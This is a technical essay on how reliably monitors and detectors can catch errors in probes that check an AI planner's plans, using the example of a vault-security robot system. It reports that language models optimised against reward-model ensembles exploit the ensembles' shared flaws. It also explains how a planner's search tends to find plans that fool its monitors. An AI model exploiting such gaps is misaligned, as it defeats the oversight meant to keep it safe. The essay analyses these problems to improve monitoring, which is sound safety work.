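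Six of the programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and eight failed together in two of those. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The observed number was about 100 standard deviations higher, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence with 99% confidence.

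About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For example, some students forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Other programs failed together because of faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the code, as they explain in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Two probes might likewise have very different weights and still be wrong on the same inputs.

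Knight and Leveson were replying to Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students, who blamed the result on a casual development process and a small programming problem. In their own experiment with six programs, the critics had found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson responded that programs can fail together without having identical faults, and that the critics had never tested for independence. A NASA team that included one of the critics did test for independence, using 20 programs developed by a method close to the critics' own, and also rejected it.

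In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the average failure rate was 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for a majority vote among three, and they did not conclude that redundancy is useless. We can also use their published counts to estimate how well comparing two programs would have detected failures. On average, a program failed in 702 of the million cases and a pair failed together in about 13, so the comparison would have caught about 98% of failures. If the programs had failed independently, a pair would have failed together in only about 0.36 cases. The comparison would therefore have missed about 36 times as many failures as independence predicts. The 98% is also somewhat inflated, because one program caused half of all the failures.

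### Programs and answers from language models

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. It used 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the acceptance test. Two or more programs failed on the same case in 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many made the same geometrical mistake of computing the circle that passes through three points, when the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them.

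Majority voting again helped on average. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and 68% of the groups never failed. But a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the programs in the group make, so the worst groups still failed on 419 cases.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested voting among programs that twelve language models wrote for 224 problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and only 24% when all five came from the same model. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. The failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. If probes behave the same way, their agreement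 will be least informative in unusual situations, where the vault company most needs a warning.

Language models also share mistakes when they answer questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random choices would match 33% of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers. Two yes-or-no probes always give the same answer when both are wrong, so the company instead needs to know how often both are wrong.

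How well a detector based on disagreement works depends heavily on the number of possible answers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions, most of which had ten options. They all chose the same wrong option on only one of the 160, so an alarm triggered by any disagreement would have missed only that one. If the 160 had been yes-or-no questions, the alarm would have missed them all, because models that are all wrong on such a question must give the same answer.

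Disagreement between models can help detect errors even when a majority vote is less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions and the best model on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. An alarm for any disagreement would therefore have missed the best model's errors on at most 1.6% of questions. Since that model was wrong on 9.5%, the alarm would have caught at least 83% of its errors. However, it would also have reduced coverage by sounding whenever a single weak model disagreed with fourteen correct ones.

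### Reward models that share a starting point

The closest well-studied parallel to a set of probes is an ensemble of reward models. A reward model learns from people's preferences to score a language model's answers, and developers train the language model to get high scores. Several reward models can start from the same pretrained network, just as several probes can use the same world model. The language model corresponds to the planner, since training pushes it towards answers that score well, including those that the reward models wrongly score highly.

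Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained five networks from scratch that differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each network five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each task and network size. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data, but they disagreed on the answers that each model ranked highest. Models built on different pretrained networks disagreed more than models built on the same one.

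Ensembles of five reward models worked better when their members had different pretraining. In one test, the researchers used reward models to select the best of several summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare the selected summary with an ordinary one. The selected summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble built on one pretrained network, and 90% with an ensemble built on five different ones.

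But even in the more varied ensembles, every member gave high scores to answers with some of the same flaws, so disagreement would not have triggered an alarm. Language models trained to raise these scores wrote about half of their answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data had that form. In another task, summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. Optimisation can push a language model into such a region, and a planner's search could do the same.

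Researchers have since tried ensembles that need less compute. Some attach several linear scoring rules to one shared network, which is almost the same design as a set of linear probes. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes a comparison in which these ensembles were less effective against this kind of exploitation than ensembles in which each member slightly adjusts the network's weights. A hundred linear probes on one world model may therefore be less useful than a few probes on different networks.

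### Ensembles of probes

There is less direct evidence about probes. Stacey and colleagues report that CH-Wang and colleagues (2024) tried an ensemble of linear probes, which did not always generalise well. Stacey and colleagues' own tests suggest one reason. Besides probes on different layers, they tested probes that use attention, the weights a language model gives to earlier words as it writes. On familiar short answers from Llama, one attention probe and the middle-layer probe both scored 0.63. On unfamiliar ones, the attention probe scored between 0.08 and 0.24, below the middle-layer probe in every setting.

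Probes that read different parts of the network got worse under the same changes of data, so a company can't count on one to stay reliable when another fails. These averages don't show whether the probes misjudged the same answers. Two probes could each be wrong on 30% of answers and never be wrong together. A company would have to count how often they are wrong on the same answers, using data unlike the training examples, which takes little extra work once it has labels. Research on anomaly detectors gives some reason to expect overlapping mistakes, since Johnston and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between two detectors that apply different scoring rules to the same activations.

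### What the probes have in common

Probes for the same concept usually share their labels, their underlying network and the gaps in their training recordings. Each of these can cause errors in all the probes at once, and the usual ways of making probes differ remove only some of those errors.

| Shared cause | Example | Do other layers help? | Does resampling the recordings help? | Possible remedy |
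|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Guards watching the door label a tunnelled vault "intact" | No | Only if the errors are few and scattered | Labels from people who inspect the inside |
| Information the network drops | The activations contain nothing about the floor | Only if some layer still keeps it | No | A separate network, or another sensor |
| A concept the recordings don't isolate | Every staged break-in leaves the door open | Perhaps, by luck | No | Recordings of break-ins with the door closed |

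Wrong labels are especially troublesome because a probe that reproduces them looks accurate. If the company tests its probes against labels from the same guards, a probe that reads "intact" when there is a tunnel every guard overlooked will be marked correct. The reward models had a milder version of this problem. People slightly preferred longer summaries, and every member of the ensemble learned this from the same preferences, so new pretraining seeds could not remove the bias. The labels don't explain every shared bias, though. The ensemble also came to favour lists, which were about as common among the answers people rejected as among those they preferred.

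Probes on several layers can help if an early layer represents a vibration in the floor that a later one has lost. But if the first layer the company can use doesn't represent the vibration, every probe will miss it. Even a separate network can't help if the cameras never recorded the vibration, and the company then needs another sensor, such as the weighing plate.

When the recordings don't isolate the concept, probes on different layers may happen to learn different features, with one tracking the door and another the contents. But the feature that is easiest to learn at one layer may well be the easiest at the others.

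### How much a second probe still helps

Defenders of this approach can accept all this and still want a second probe. In the company's main example, the first probe is wrong once in 1,000 steps. Suppose a second probe has the same error rate and the alarm sounds whenever the two disagree. The table shows the results for different amounts of overlap between the probes' errors, with the same fallback and verified parts as before.

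| Share of the first probe's errors that the second repeats | Missed failures per million steps | Chance of keeping the vault intact over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 37% |
| Half | 500 | 61% |
| A quarter | 250 | 78% |
| One in 20 | 50 | 95% |
| One in 1,000 (independent) | 1 | 99.8% |

A second probe that repeats half of the first one's errors is far from independent, but it still halves the number of missed failures. To match the detector in the main example, which catches 95% of errors, it could repeat at most one error in 20. It would also raise far fewer alarms, because two probes with these error rates can disagree on at most 0.2% of steps, while the detector raises an alarm on 2%.

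These figures hold only if the overlap stays the same in use. A planner that searches for plans on which both probes read "intact" will tend to find their shared errors. Suppose three probes check each of 1,000 harmful plans, and the planner needs only one that gets past all three. If each probe is wrong on 2% of the plans and their errors are independent, the expected number that get past all three is 0.008. If 0.5% of the plans get past all three, the expected number is five.

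The company would find it hard to prove that its probes are independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify this assumption at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires. If three probes are each wrong on 2% of inputs and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on 8 inputs in a million. To show with 95% confidence that the joint error rate is no higher than that, the company would need about 374,000 labelled recordings with no joint errors. A large overlap is much easier to detect. If 0.5% of inputs fool all three probes, 10,000 labelled recordings of the same kind would contain about 50 joint errors, while independent probes would average fewer than one.

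## Can the rate of missed failures be bounded?

Once the company has labelled examples of its probe's errors, it can also use them to set its alarm's threshold. Setting the threshold with a method called conformal calibration gives a proven limit on the chance of missing the next error. The method works with any anomaly score, such as a Mahalanobis distance or a measure of disagreement among probes.

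### Setting the threshold from known failures

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, developed such a method for warning systems in cars and robots. To apply it to the vault, the company collects n known failures, which are inputs that the probe has read wrongly. It decides to accept a probability a of missing a new one, sorts the anomaly scores of the known failures from lowest to highest, and computes

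k = ⌊a(n + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The k-th lowest score becomes the threshold, and the detector raises an alarm at that score or above.

Suppose the company has nine failures, with scores of 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11 and 14, and accepts a 20% chance of a miss. Then k is 2 and the threshold is 3. If the next failure comes from the same source as the other nine, its score is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. The detector misses the failure only if that score ranks lowest or second lowest, which has a probability of 2 in 10. In general, the probability of a miss is at most k/(n + 1), which is never more than a.

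If a(n + 1) is less than 1, k is zero and there is no score to use as the threshold, so the detector has to raise an alarm on every reading. To avoid this, the company needs at least 1/a − 1 known failures. The last column of the table assumes that the probe is wrong once in 1,000 steps.

| Accepted chance of a miss | Known failures needed | Labelled recordings needed to find them |
|---|---|---|
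| 10% | 9 | about 9,000 |
| 5% | 19 | about 19,000 |
| 1% | 99 | about 99,000 |
| 0.1% | 999 | about 999,000 |

Luo and colleagues prove that a better rule can't avoid this if it uses only the order of the scores. To guarantee a miss rate of at most a from n known failures, such a rule must raise a false alarm on at least 1 − (n + 1)a of the safe cases. With 99 known failures and a limit of 0.1%, that is at least 90% of them. Robotics researchers have worked with much looser limits. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) calibrates a warning system for a quadcopter on 25 unsafe flights, so the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is 1 in 26, or about 4%.

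The limit on misses holds even for a useless anomaly score, but the detector then raises many false alarms. If the score were a random number, a detector that caught 95% of wrong readings would also raise an alarm on 95% of correct ones. If the scores follow equal normal curves, as assumed earlier, a detector with the AUROC of 0.87 from EleutherAI's harder test would have to raise an alarm on about 52% of correct readings to catch 95% of wrong ones. Luo and colleagues kept false alarms below 1% in many of their tests, usually with about 50 unsafe examples. But their score for driving was a predicted distance to other cars, which is directly related to whether a collision will happen.

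### What the limit promises

The company needed 59 known failures to show with 95% confidence that its detector catches at least 95% of errors. Conformal calibration needs only 19 because its guarantee is weaker. Its 5% limit on missed failures is an average over all the sets of 19 failures that the company might have collected. Some of those sets contain only high scores, which makes the threshold too high. With 19 failures, there is a 38% chance that the detector misses more than 5% of future failures, and a 14% chance that it misses more than 10%. With 59 failures and the threshold at the lowest score, the chance of missing more than 5% falls to about 5%.

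If the company accepted the same weaker kind of guarantee for the probe alone, it would need about 19,000 error-free recordings instead of 57,000, so the saving isn't a reason to prefer the detector over certification.

The limit also applies to each failure separately, so several misses can still come together. Luo and colleagues point out that this matters little to a driver who will have at most one collision, but more to a company with a large fleet. The vault is more like the fleet, because if the detector misses a thief's tunnel at one step, it will probably miss it at the next thousand steps too. For the same reason, 999 frames from one staged break-in don't count as 999 known failures. In Luo and colleagues' example, each calibration case comes from a different driving scene.

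### When future failures differ from the known ones

The argument about ranks requires the known failures and the new one to be exchangeable. Every ordering of them must be equally likely, so that any of them was equally likely to be the new one. Independent draws from one distribution meet this requirement, but independence isn't necessary.

Distribution shift breaks this assumption. Suppose every known failure comes from a staged break-in through the door, and the detector catches 95% of them. In use, half of the failures are break-ins through the door and half come from tunnels that leave the activations looking ordinary, and the detector catches only 2% of the tunnel failures. It then misses 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 98% = 51.5% of all failures, even though the company calibrated it correctly.

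The way a company finds failures can cause the same problem even if the building never changes. If guards inspect the vault only after an alarm, every failure they discover has a score above the current threshold. A company that recalibrates on those failures will set the new threshold too high. To avoid this, the guards would also have to inspect the vault at random times when no alarm has sounded, and look under the floor.

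Luo and colleagues suggest collecting new examples after a shift, since the method needs so few. This is practical for a robot that drops things, because dropped objects are easy to count. But the vault company may not learn that thieves have changed their methods until it has been robbed.

If the company can describe the shift exactly, it can correct for it with weighted conformal prediction, which Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each failure x receives a weight

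r(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of such a failure when the company collected its examples and q(x) is the probability in use. For a new reading, the detector adds the reading's own weight to the weights of all known failures with the same score or a lower one. It divides the sum by the total weight of the known failures and the new reading, and raises an alarm unless the result is at most a. When all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary method.

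Suppose the company has 99 known failures, of which 90 are door break-ins and nine are tunnels, and expects half of all future failures to be tunnels. Each door break-in gets a weight of 0.55 and each tunnel a weight of 5.5, so the known failures have a total weight of 99. A new reading that looks like a tunnel adds another 5.5, which is 5.3% of the new total of 104.5. If the company accepts a 5% chance of a miss, the detector has to raise an alarm on every reading that looks like a tunnel, because nine known tunnels are too few. The 99 known failures would have been plenty if the mix of failures had stayed the same.

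The method therefore needs the value of r for every known failure and every new reading. If the known failures include no tunnels, p(x) is zero for a tunnel and no weighting can help. The detector also has to recognise a tunnel-like reading from its activations to weight it correctly, which is impossible if the activations contain no information about the floor.

In practice, engineers would try to estimate r by comparing unlabelled readings from before and after the shift. This comparison gives the ratio for all readings, but the method requires the ratio for wrong readings only. The two ratios are equal, apart from a constant that cancels out, if the shift doesn't change the probe's chance of error at any given activation vector. The results of Stacey and colleagues give reason to doubt that this condition holds.

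### Why trusted examples are not enough

A company with no known failures might try to learn its detector from the trusted set alone, as with a Mahalanobis distance. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, examined whether any algorithm can do this reliably. In their setting, an algorithm learns from examples of a familiar distribution. It must then classify the familiar inputs and flag the unfamiliar ones in a mixture of unknown proportions. The task is learnable if, given enough examples, a single algorithm comes as close as desired to the best available rule, at a guaranteed rate, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

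The setting covers probe errors if we define "familiar" inputs as those the probe gets right and "unfamiliar" inputs as those it gets wrong. The trusted set then contains only familiar inputs.

Fang and colleagues prove that the task is not learnable if the two distributions can be anything, because they may overlap. Suppose the same activations occur on quiet days and when a thief is in the tunnel. The best rule accepts these activations if tunnels are very rare and flags them if tunnels are common. Recordings of quiet days don't show how common tunnels are, so no algorithm can choose correctly in both cases.

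Even without overlap, the task is not learnable if the set of rules has a finite VC dimension and meets two mild conditions: at least one rule flags each input, and there is no upper limit on how many inputs a rule can accept. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way, which is d + 1 for linear rules on d activations. A finite VC dimension normally guarantees success in ordinary learning.

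Later work strengthened these results. Fang, Li and colleagues prove similar impossibility theorems for AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), so a better threshold alone would not solve the problem. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025), Garov and Chaudhuri allow any set of rules and let the number of examples needed vary from one pair of distributions to another. They find that the task is still impossible in general, even when the two distributions don't overlap.

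The theorems still allow several ways to bound missed failures, all of which restrict the possible distributions. The simplest is to assume a gap, meaning that every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can then accept anything within τ of a trusted example and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the trusted set grows. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that this works, and that the company can calculate in advance how many trusted examples it needs if it knows a limit on the size of the familiar region. They also get positive results without a gap if one of the distributions is smooth enough.

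A concept probe is unlikely to have such a gap, because feature collapse can place a tunnel's activations among those of quiet days. Even if there were a gap, the company would need a trusted example near every ordinary activation. Halving a cube along each of 3,584 dimensions produces about 10^1,079 smaller cubes, so the company could have enough examples only if ordinary activations fill a tiny part of the space.

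Fang and colleagues also prove that neural networks can learn the task without overlap if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Activations technically meet this condition because computers store them with limited precision. But with 16 bits per entry, a vector of 3,584 entries has 2^57,344 possible values, and a trusted set would contain practically none of them.

Another exception is that, if only a limited number of familiar distributions are possible, the task is learnable when one rule comes close to the best possible performance on familiar inputs and on every kind of unfamiliar input at once. Even for a company with a single building, no such rule exists if some failures at the vault produce the same activations as quiet days. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

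### Using unlabelled readings

These impossibility results assume that the learner receives no readings from the building in use before it has to answer. The company does have readings from that building, but they are unlabelled. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) uses unlabelled inputs to limit missed errors under any change in the inputs, including changes by an adversary who knows the classifier.

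Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a classifier h on the labelled examples. It then searches the set of candidate rules for one that agrees with h on every labelled example but disagrees with it on many inputs in the unlabelled batch. It rejects all inputs on which the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no such rule.

This works because the true rule is one of the candidates. If h were wrong on many of the inputs that the algorithm still accepted, the true rule would agree with h on the labelled examples and disagree with it on much of the batch, so the search would have continued. Unlike El-Yaniv and Wiener's classifier, Rejectron ignores disagreements that affect few inputs in the batch, so it can answer more often, but it may make a few errors.

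Unlabelled inputs can together reveal a problem that no single reading would. Suppose a breach corresponds to an unknown range of weights on the vault's plate, and no training recording contains a breach. The recorded weights leave a few gaps, and the breach range must lie inside one of them. If 500 new readings fall into one gap, each looks harmless, but all 500 could be errors. Rejecting all readings in any gap that contains more than 20 new ones limits the number of errors to 20.

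With n labelled examples and n unlabelled inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with high probability, at most a share 2ε of inputs in use are both accepted and wrong. At most a share ε of inputs like those in training are rejected. Apart from a small extra term,

ε = √(8d ln(2n) / n)

where d is the VC dimension of the candidate rules. The share of inputs that are accepted and wrong is exactly the missed-failure term in the earlier three-term inequality. To bring it down to the main example's 5 × 10⁻⁵ for linear probes on 3,584 activations, the company would need about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ labelled recordings. With only two activations, it would still need about a trillion. For some sets of rules, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that errors and rejections together can't shrink faster than √(d/n), so reducing them tenfold takes a hundred times as many examples.

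The guarantee also rests on several other assumptions, and the vault probe meets them only in part.

| Assumption | Does the vault probe meet it? |
|---|---|
| One candidate rule is right on every input, in training and in use | Doubtful for linear rules, and impossible if the activations omit the tunnel |
| The labels are correct | Only if somebody inspects the inside of the vault |
| The detector can examine a large batch before it answers | Yes for candidate plans, but not for a live reading that needs an immediate answer |

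Goldwasser and colleagues also study the case where the best candidate is wrong on a share η of inputs. No method can then guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below roughly √η. If the best probe is wrong once in 1,000 readings, √η is about 3%. Rejections in use also have no fixed limit, because a building that has changed completely may force the algorithm to reject everything.

In a small experiment, a classifier trained on lower-case handwritten letters was tested on a mixture of lower-case and capital letters. The simplest version of a related algorithm, which doesn't use the training labels, rejected mostly capitals and was highly accurate on the letters it accepted.

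### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study learners that accept or reject a whole batch of inputs instead of judging each input. The learner receives labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled inputs from use, and supplies a classifier if it accepts the batch. If it accepts, the classifier's error rate in use is, with high probability, at most ε, however the inputs have changed. The learner must nearly always accept when the inputs have not changed, which rules out a learner that avoids errors by rejecting every batch.

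One of their methods compares the moments of the two sets of inputs. Moments are the averages of the entries, of their squares and of products of several entries. Suppose an open door always goes with missing contents in the training recordings. If the contents are often missing behind a closed door during use, the average product of the two changes, and the learner rejects the batch. One theft by tunnel among 10,000 readings hardly changes that average, so the company could use this method to check whether last month's readings were reliable as a group, but not to catch the first thief who tunnels in.

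Linear probes suit this theory fairly well, because Klivans and colleagues have efficient algorithms for linear rules. The algorithms assume that the training inputs follow a known, well-behaved distribution, such as a normal distribution. Activations may instead form separate clusters, as in the research that Ganguly and colleagues describe. For linear rules whose boundary can lie anywhere, the running time also grows as d raised to a multiple of log(1/ε), where d is the number of activations and ε is the error limit. With 3,584 activations, an error limit of one in 1,000 and an exponent equal to the natural logarithm of 1/ε, the algorithm would already need over 10²⁴ steps. It is much faster if the boundary passes through the centre of the training data. The company could try to arrange this by staging break-ins for half of its recordings.

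Some single rule in the set the probe is chosen from must also work well both in training and in use. Let λ be the lowest sum of those two error rates that any one rule in the set can achieve. No method of this kind can guarantee an error rate much below λ. If the relationship between activations and the concept changes, λ may be large, and the company can't measure it without labels from the building in use.

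### Combining confidence in a proof's assumptions

The vault's safety proof relies on the probe, but it also assumes that the world model predicts the building well and that the cameras work. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) combines separate monitors for such assumptions into a single estimate of whether a proof currently applies.

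Engineers first verify the system under explicit assumptions and write a logical formula for which combinations of assumptions are enough for safety. For each assumption, they then build a monitor that outputs the probability that the assumption holds. They calibrate each monitor so that, for example, the assumption holds on 90% of the occasions when the monitor outputs 90%. Finally, they combine the outputs in a way that suits the formula.

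Suppose the vault proof needs all three assumptions, and the monitors give 99% confidence for the world model, 95% for the probe and 98% for the cameras. If the assumptions hold or fail independently, given what the monitors observe, the combined confidence is the product, about 92.2%. Without independence, the company can subtract the failure probabilities of 1%, 5% and 2% from 100%, which guarantees at least 92%. The difference is tiny here, but with two monitors at 60%, the product is 36% and the guaranteed minimum is 20%.

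An overconfident monitor is more dangerous than an overly cautious one. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore define a conservative calibration error, the largest amount by which a monitor's confidence exceeds the true probability. They prove a bound on this error for the product of the individual monitors' confidences, if those monitors are good enough. In tests on a simulated car climbing a hill and an underwater vehicle, the combined monitors predicted safety violations and were better calibrated than the individual ones.

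The combined figure matches the true chance of safety only if a broken assumption usually leads to harm. The vault probe doesn't quite meet this condition, because a false "not intact" breaks the assumption that the reading is correct but only stops a harmless plan. The company could instead monitor the narrower assumption that the probe never gives a false "intact".

Calibration alone doesn't make a monitor useful. If the probe is right on 99.9% of readings, a monitor that outputs 99.9% every time is perfectly calibrated but can't show which readings are more likely to be wrong. To calibrate a better monitor, the company needs labelled errors that resemble future ones, so it faces the same exchangeability problem as before.

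### How a planner's search changes the error rate

An error rate depends on how often each input occurs. Bensalem and colleagues express it as the total probability of the inputs that a network gets wrong. The vault planner changes those probabilities because its search for "intact" plans also finds inputs that the probe gets wrong.

Suppose that one in 10,000 plans would breach the vault although the probe reads "intact" and no alarm sounds. If the planner examines N independent plans, the probability that at least one of them is such a plan is

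1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^N

| Plans examined | Chance that at least one is an undetected false "intact" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

The planner may find a harmful plan and not choose it. If it picked at random from its 10,000 plans, the chance of carrying out a harmful one would still be one in 10,000. But if the planner always picks the plan it ranks best, and harmful plans always rank best, it will carry out a harmful one after 63% of its searches.

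To reduce this figure to 1%, the company would have to cut undetected false readings to about one in a million plans. If the probe alone gives a false "intact" on one plan in 1,000, the detector can miss at most one in 1,000 of those errors. By the earlier calculation, the company needs at least 999 known failures to guarantee that.

Real plans are rarely independent. If the 10,000 plans are 100 groups of near-copies and the probe gives every plan in a group the same reading, the chance of encountering an undetected error falls to about 1%. The chance may be much higher than in the table if the planner uses the probe's score to guide its search, because it then moves towards whatever raises the score. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an adversary who finds a single error can repeat it. A planner can do the same without being adversarial if it saves and reuses the successful plans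 that need the fewest resources.

Rejectron's guarantee still holds against this kind of adversary, because the algorithm selects what to reject after examining the batch. But the guarantee limits the share of errors in the batch, and the planner carries out only one plan. If a batch of 10,000 plans contains five undetected errors, the planner may pick one of them.

The company can partly solve the problem by calibrating on the plans that the planner chooses. It would run the planner many times in a simulation, let it search as widely as it will in use, and label only the final choices. The failures among them would be exchangeable with future ones, as long as the simulation matched the building. This requires that the planner not use the alarm to guide its search, because otherwise changing the threshold would change which plans it chose. A larger search, a retrained probe or a new type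 of robot would also change the choices, so the company would have to collect failures again.

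## What the system does after an alarm

Even a well-calibrated alarm protects the vault only if the response to it works. In its calculations so far, the company has assumed a fallback that fails once in 10,000 alarms. Whether a real fallback can come close to that rate depends largely on what the system is doing when the alarm sounds.

### What a fallback needs

A fallback must be safe to start from whatever state the system is in when the alarm comes, must work without the doubtful reading, and must have enough time to act. For a maintenance robot rolling down a corridor, braking meets all three conditions. The robot can brake safely anywhere in the corridor, its brakes don't use the vault probe, and it needs only a metre to stop. A safe fallback is harder to find for a robot that has just unscrewed a heavy shelf and is holding it against the vault wall, because switching off its motors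 would drop the shelf.

When a language model gives advice, an alarm about the probe may come too late. Suppose the model tells a guard that she can safely disconnect a floor sensor, and she does so before the alarm. To prevent this, the system would have to hold back each answer until the check has finished, which adds a delay. Withholding an answer can also be dangerous, for example if the guard has asked what to do about a gas leak.

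The vault planner's probe reads predicted states before the robots move, so the planner can drop the plan after an alarm, as long as the building is currently safe. But if a thief has already emptied the vault, none of the planner's fallbacks can recover the contents.

### Keeping a way out open

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) build these conditions into a controller in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*. In model predictive control (MPC), a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Their systems use a neural network to estimate position from camera images. Sinha and colleagues assume the network may fail completely, but some simpler measurements, such as speed, always stay accurate.

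The designers first choose a recovery set, the states in which a simple rule can keep the system safe using only the simpler measurements. For a delivery drone, this might be every state in which it has landed in a field with its motors off. At each step the controller computes a normal plan and a fallback plan. The fallback plan must reach the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, in any wind within known limits. Both plans start with the same action, so the drone can still follow the rest of the fallback plan after taking it. If the camera network then fails, the drone follows the fallback plan, which the controller made while the position estimate was still good.

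Simplex controllers also switch to a backup before it is too late, but their designers normally assume that the switch has access to the system's state. Sinha and colleagues' controller has to prepare for losing that access. In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road on which it must not land. The controller kept a landing area on the near side within reach, slowed the drone down, and committed to crossing only when it had found a plan that could end on the far side. With a comparison controller that looked for a fallback only after the camera network failed, the drone came down on the road.

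The drones had a perfect alarm, so Sinha and colleagues tested a realistic one on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. They trained its camera network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then exposed it to rain, snow and darkness. If the alarm sounded, the aircraft would brake to a stop. The alarm used an anomaly score from an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, usually badly when they are unfamiliar. It was supposed to sound by the time the position estimate was off by more than 1.3 metres sideways or 7 degrees in heading.

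To set the threshold, they adapted the conformal method of Luo and colleagues, counting only the first failure in each run. If A is the number of calibration runs that contain a failure, the probability that the alarm comes too late, given that the network fails, is at most

δ + 1/(A + 1) + TV

where δ is a risk level that the designers choose. TV is the total variation distance between the failures in calibration and those in use, the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event. It is 0 if the failures come from the same distribution, and 1 if they have nothing in common, in which case the bound is useless.

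Sinha and colleagues calibrated the alarm on 100 runs and tested it on 900 more from the same mix of weather. With the total risk limit at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs in which it braked would otherwise have ended in failure. False alarms were close to zero even with a limit of 5%.

The guarantee covers the whole system, including the fallback, so it is the closest existing model for what the vault company wants. It assumes that the simpler measurements never fail, that disturbances stay within known limits, and that a fallback plan exists at the start. TV is zero only if the environment stays the same and the designers collect their calibration runs with the same controller and a supervisor that knows the true position. For its own calibration runs, the company would need a supervisor that knows when the vault probe is wrong. The controller can't return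 to normal operation after an alarm, so a single false alarm ends the run.

### Treating uncertainty as a danger

Sinha and colleagues could write down how an aircraft moves. For a robot that handles loose objects, engineers may have only a learned world model, which can be wrong about the situations a fallback has to avoid. For example, in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a small car that had never entered a forbidden area. When they used the model to predict a drive into that area, the predicted car jumped to a safe place. A safety filter that relied on this prediction would let the car go in.

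Their method, UNISafe, treats high uncertainty as a failure in its own right. Several networks predict the next latent state, and the method measures how much their predictions disagree, after subtracting the randomness that each network expects anyway. If ℓ is the failure classifier's score, u the disagreement and ε a threshold, the safety margin is

min{ℓ, κ(ε − u)}

where κ is a positive constant. With ℓ = 0.8, u = 1.5, ε = 1 and κ = 1, the classifier rates the state as safe, but the margin is −0.5, so the state counts as a failure.

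The method then learns a safety value, which measures how close the robot will come to failure even if it acts as safely as it can. When a proposed action would lower this value to or below a small threshold, a fallback policy takes over. The alarm can therefore sound before the robot reaches an unfamiliar state, while it can still avoid that state by staying in familiar ones.

The measure of disagreement uses both the current state and the proposed action, which matters because a false prediction that the car is in a safe place looks ordinary. In a test where every failure lay outside the training data, a filter based on how unusual the latent state was recognised 56% of unsafe states, while UNISafe recognised 95%. The threshold matters just as much, since raising it by 0.3 cut UNISafe's figure to 43%.

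Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal calibration, using only familiar runs because they had no labelled examples of unfamiliar ones. This guarantees, with a chosen probability, that at least a chosen share of the steps in a new run like those in training will stay below the threshold. The guarantee limits false alarms but does not limit missed failures.

In the main simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without letting the top block fall off the bottom one. Each filter was tested from 1,000 starting positions.

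| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, without separating out randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

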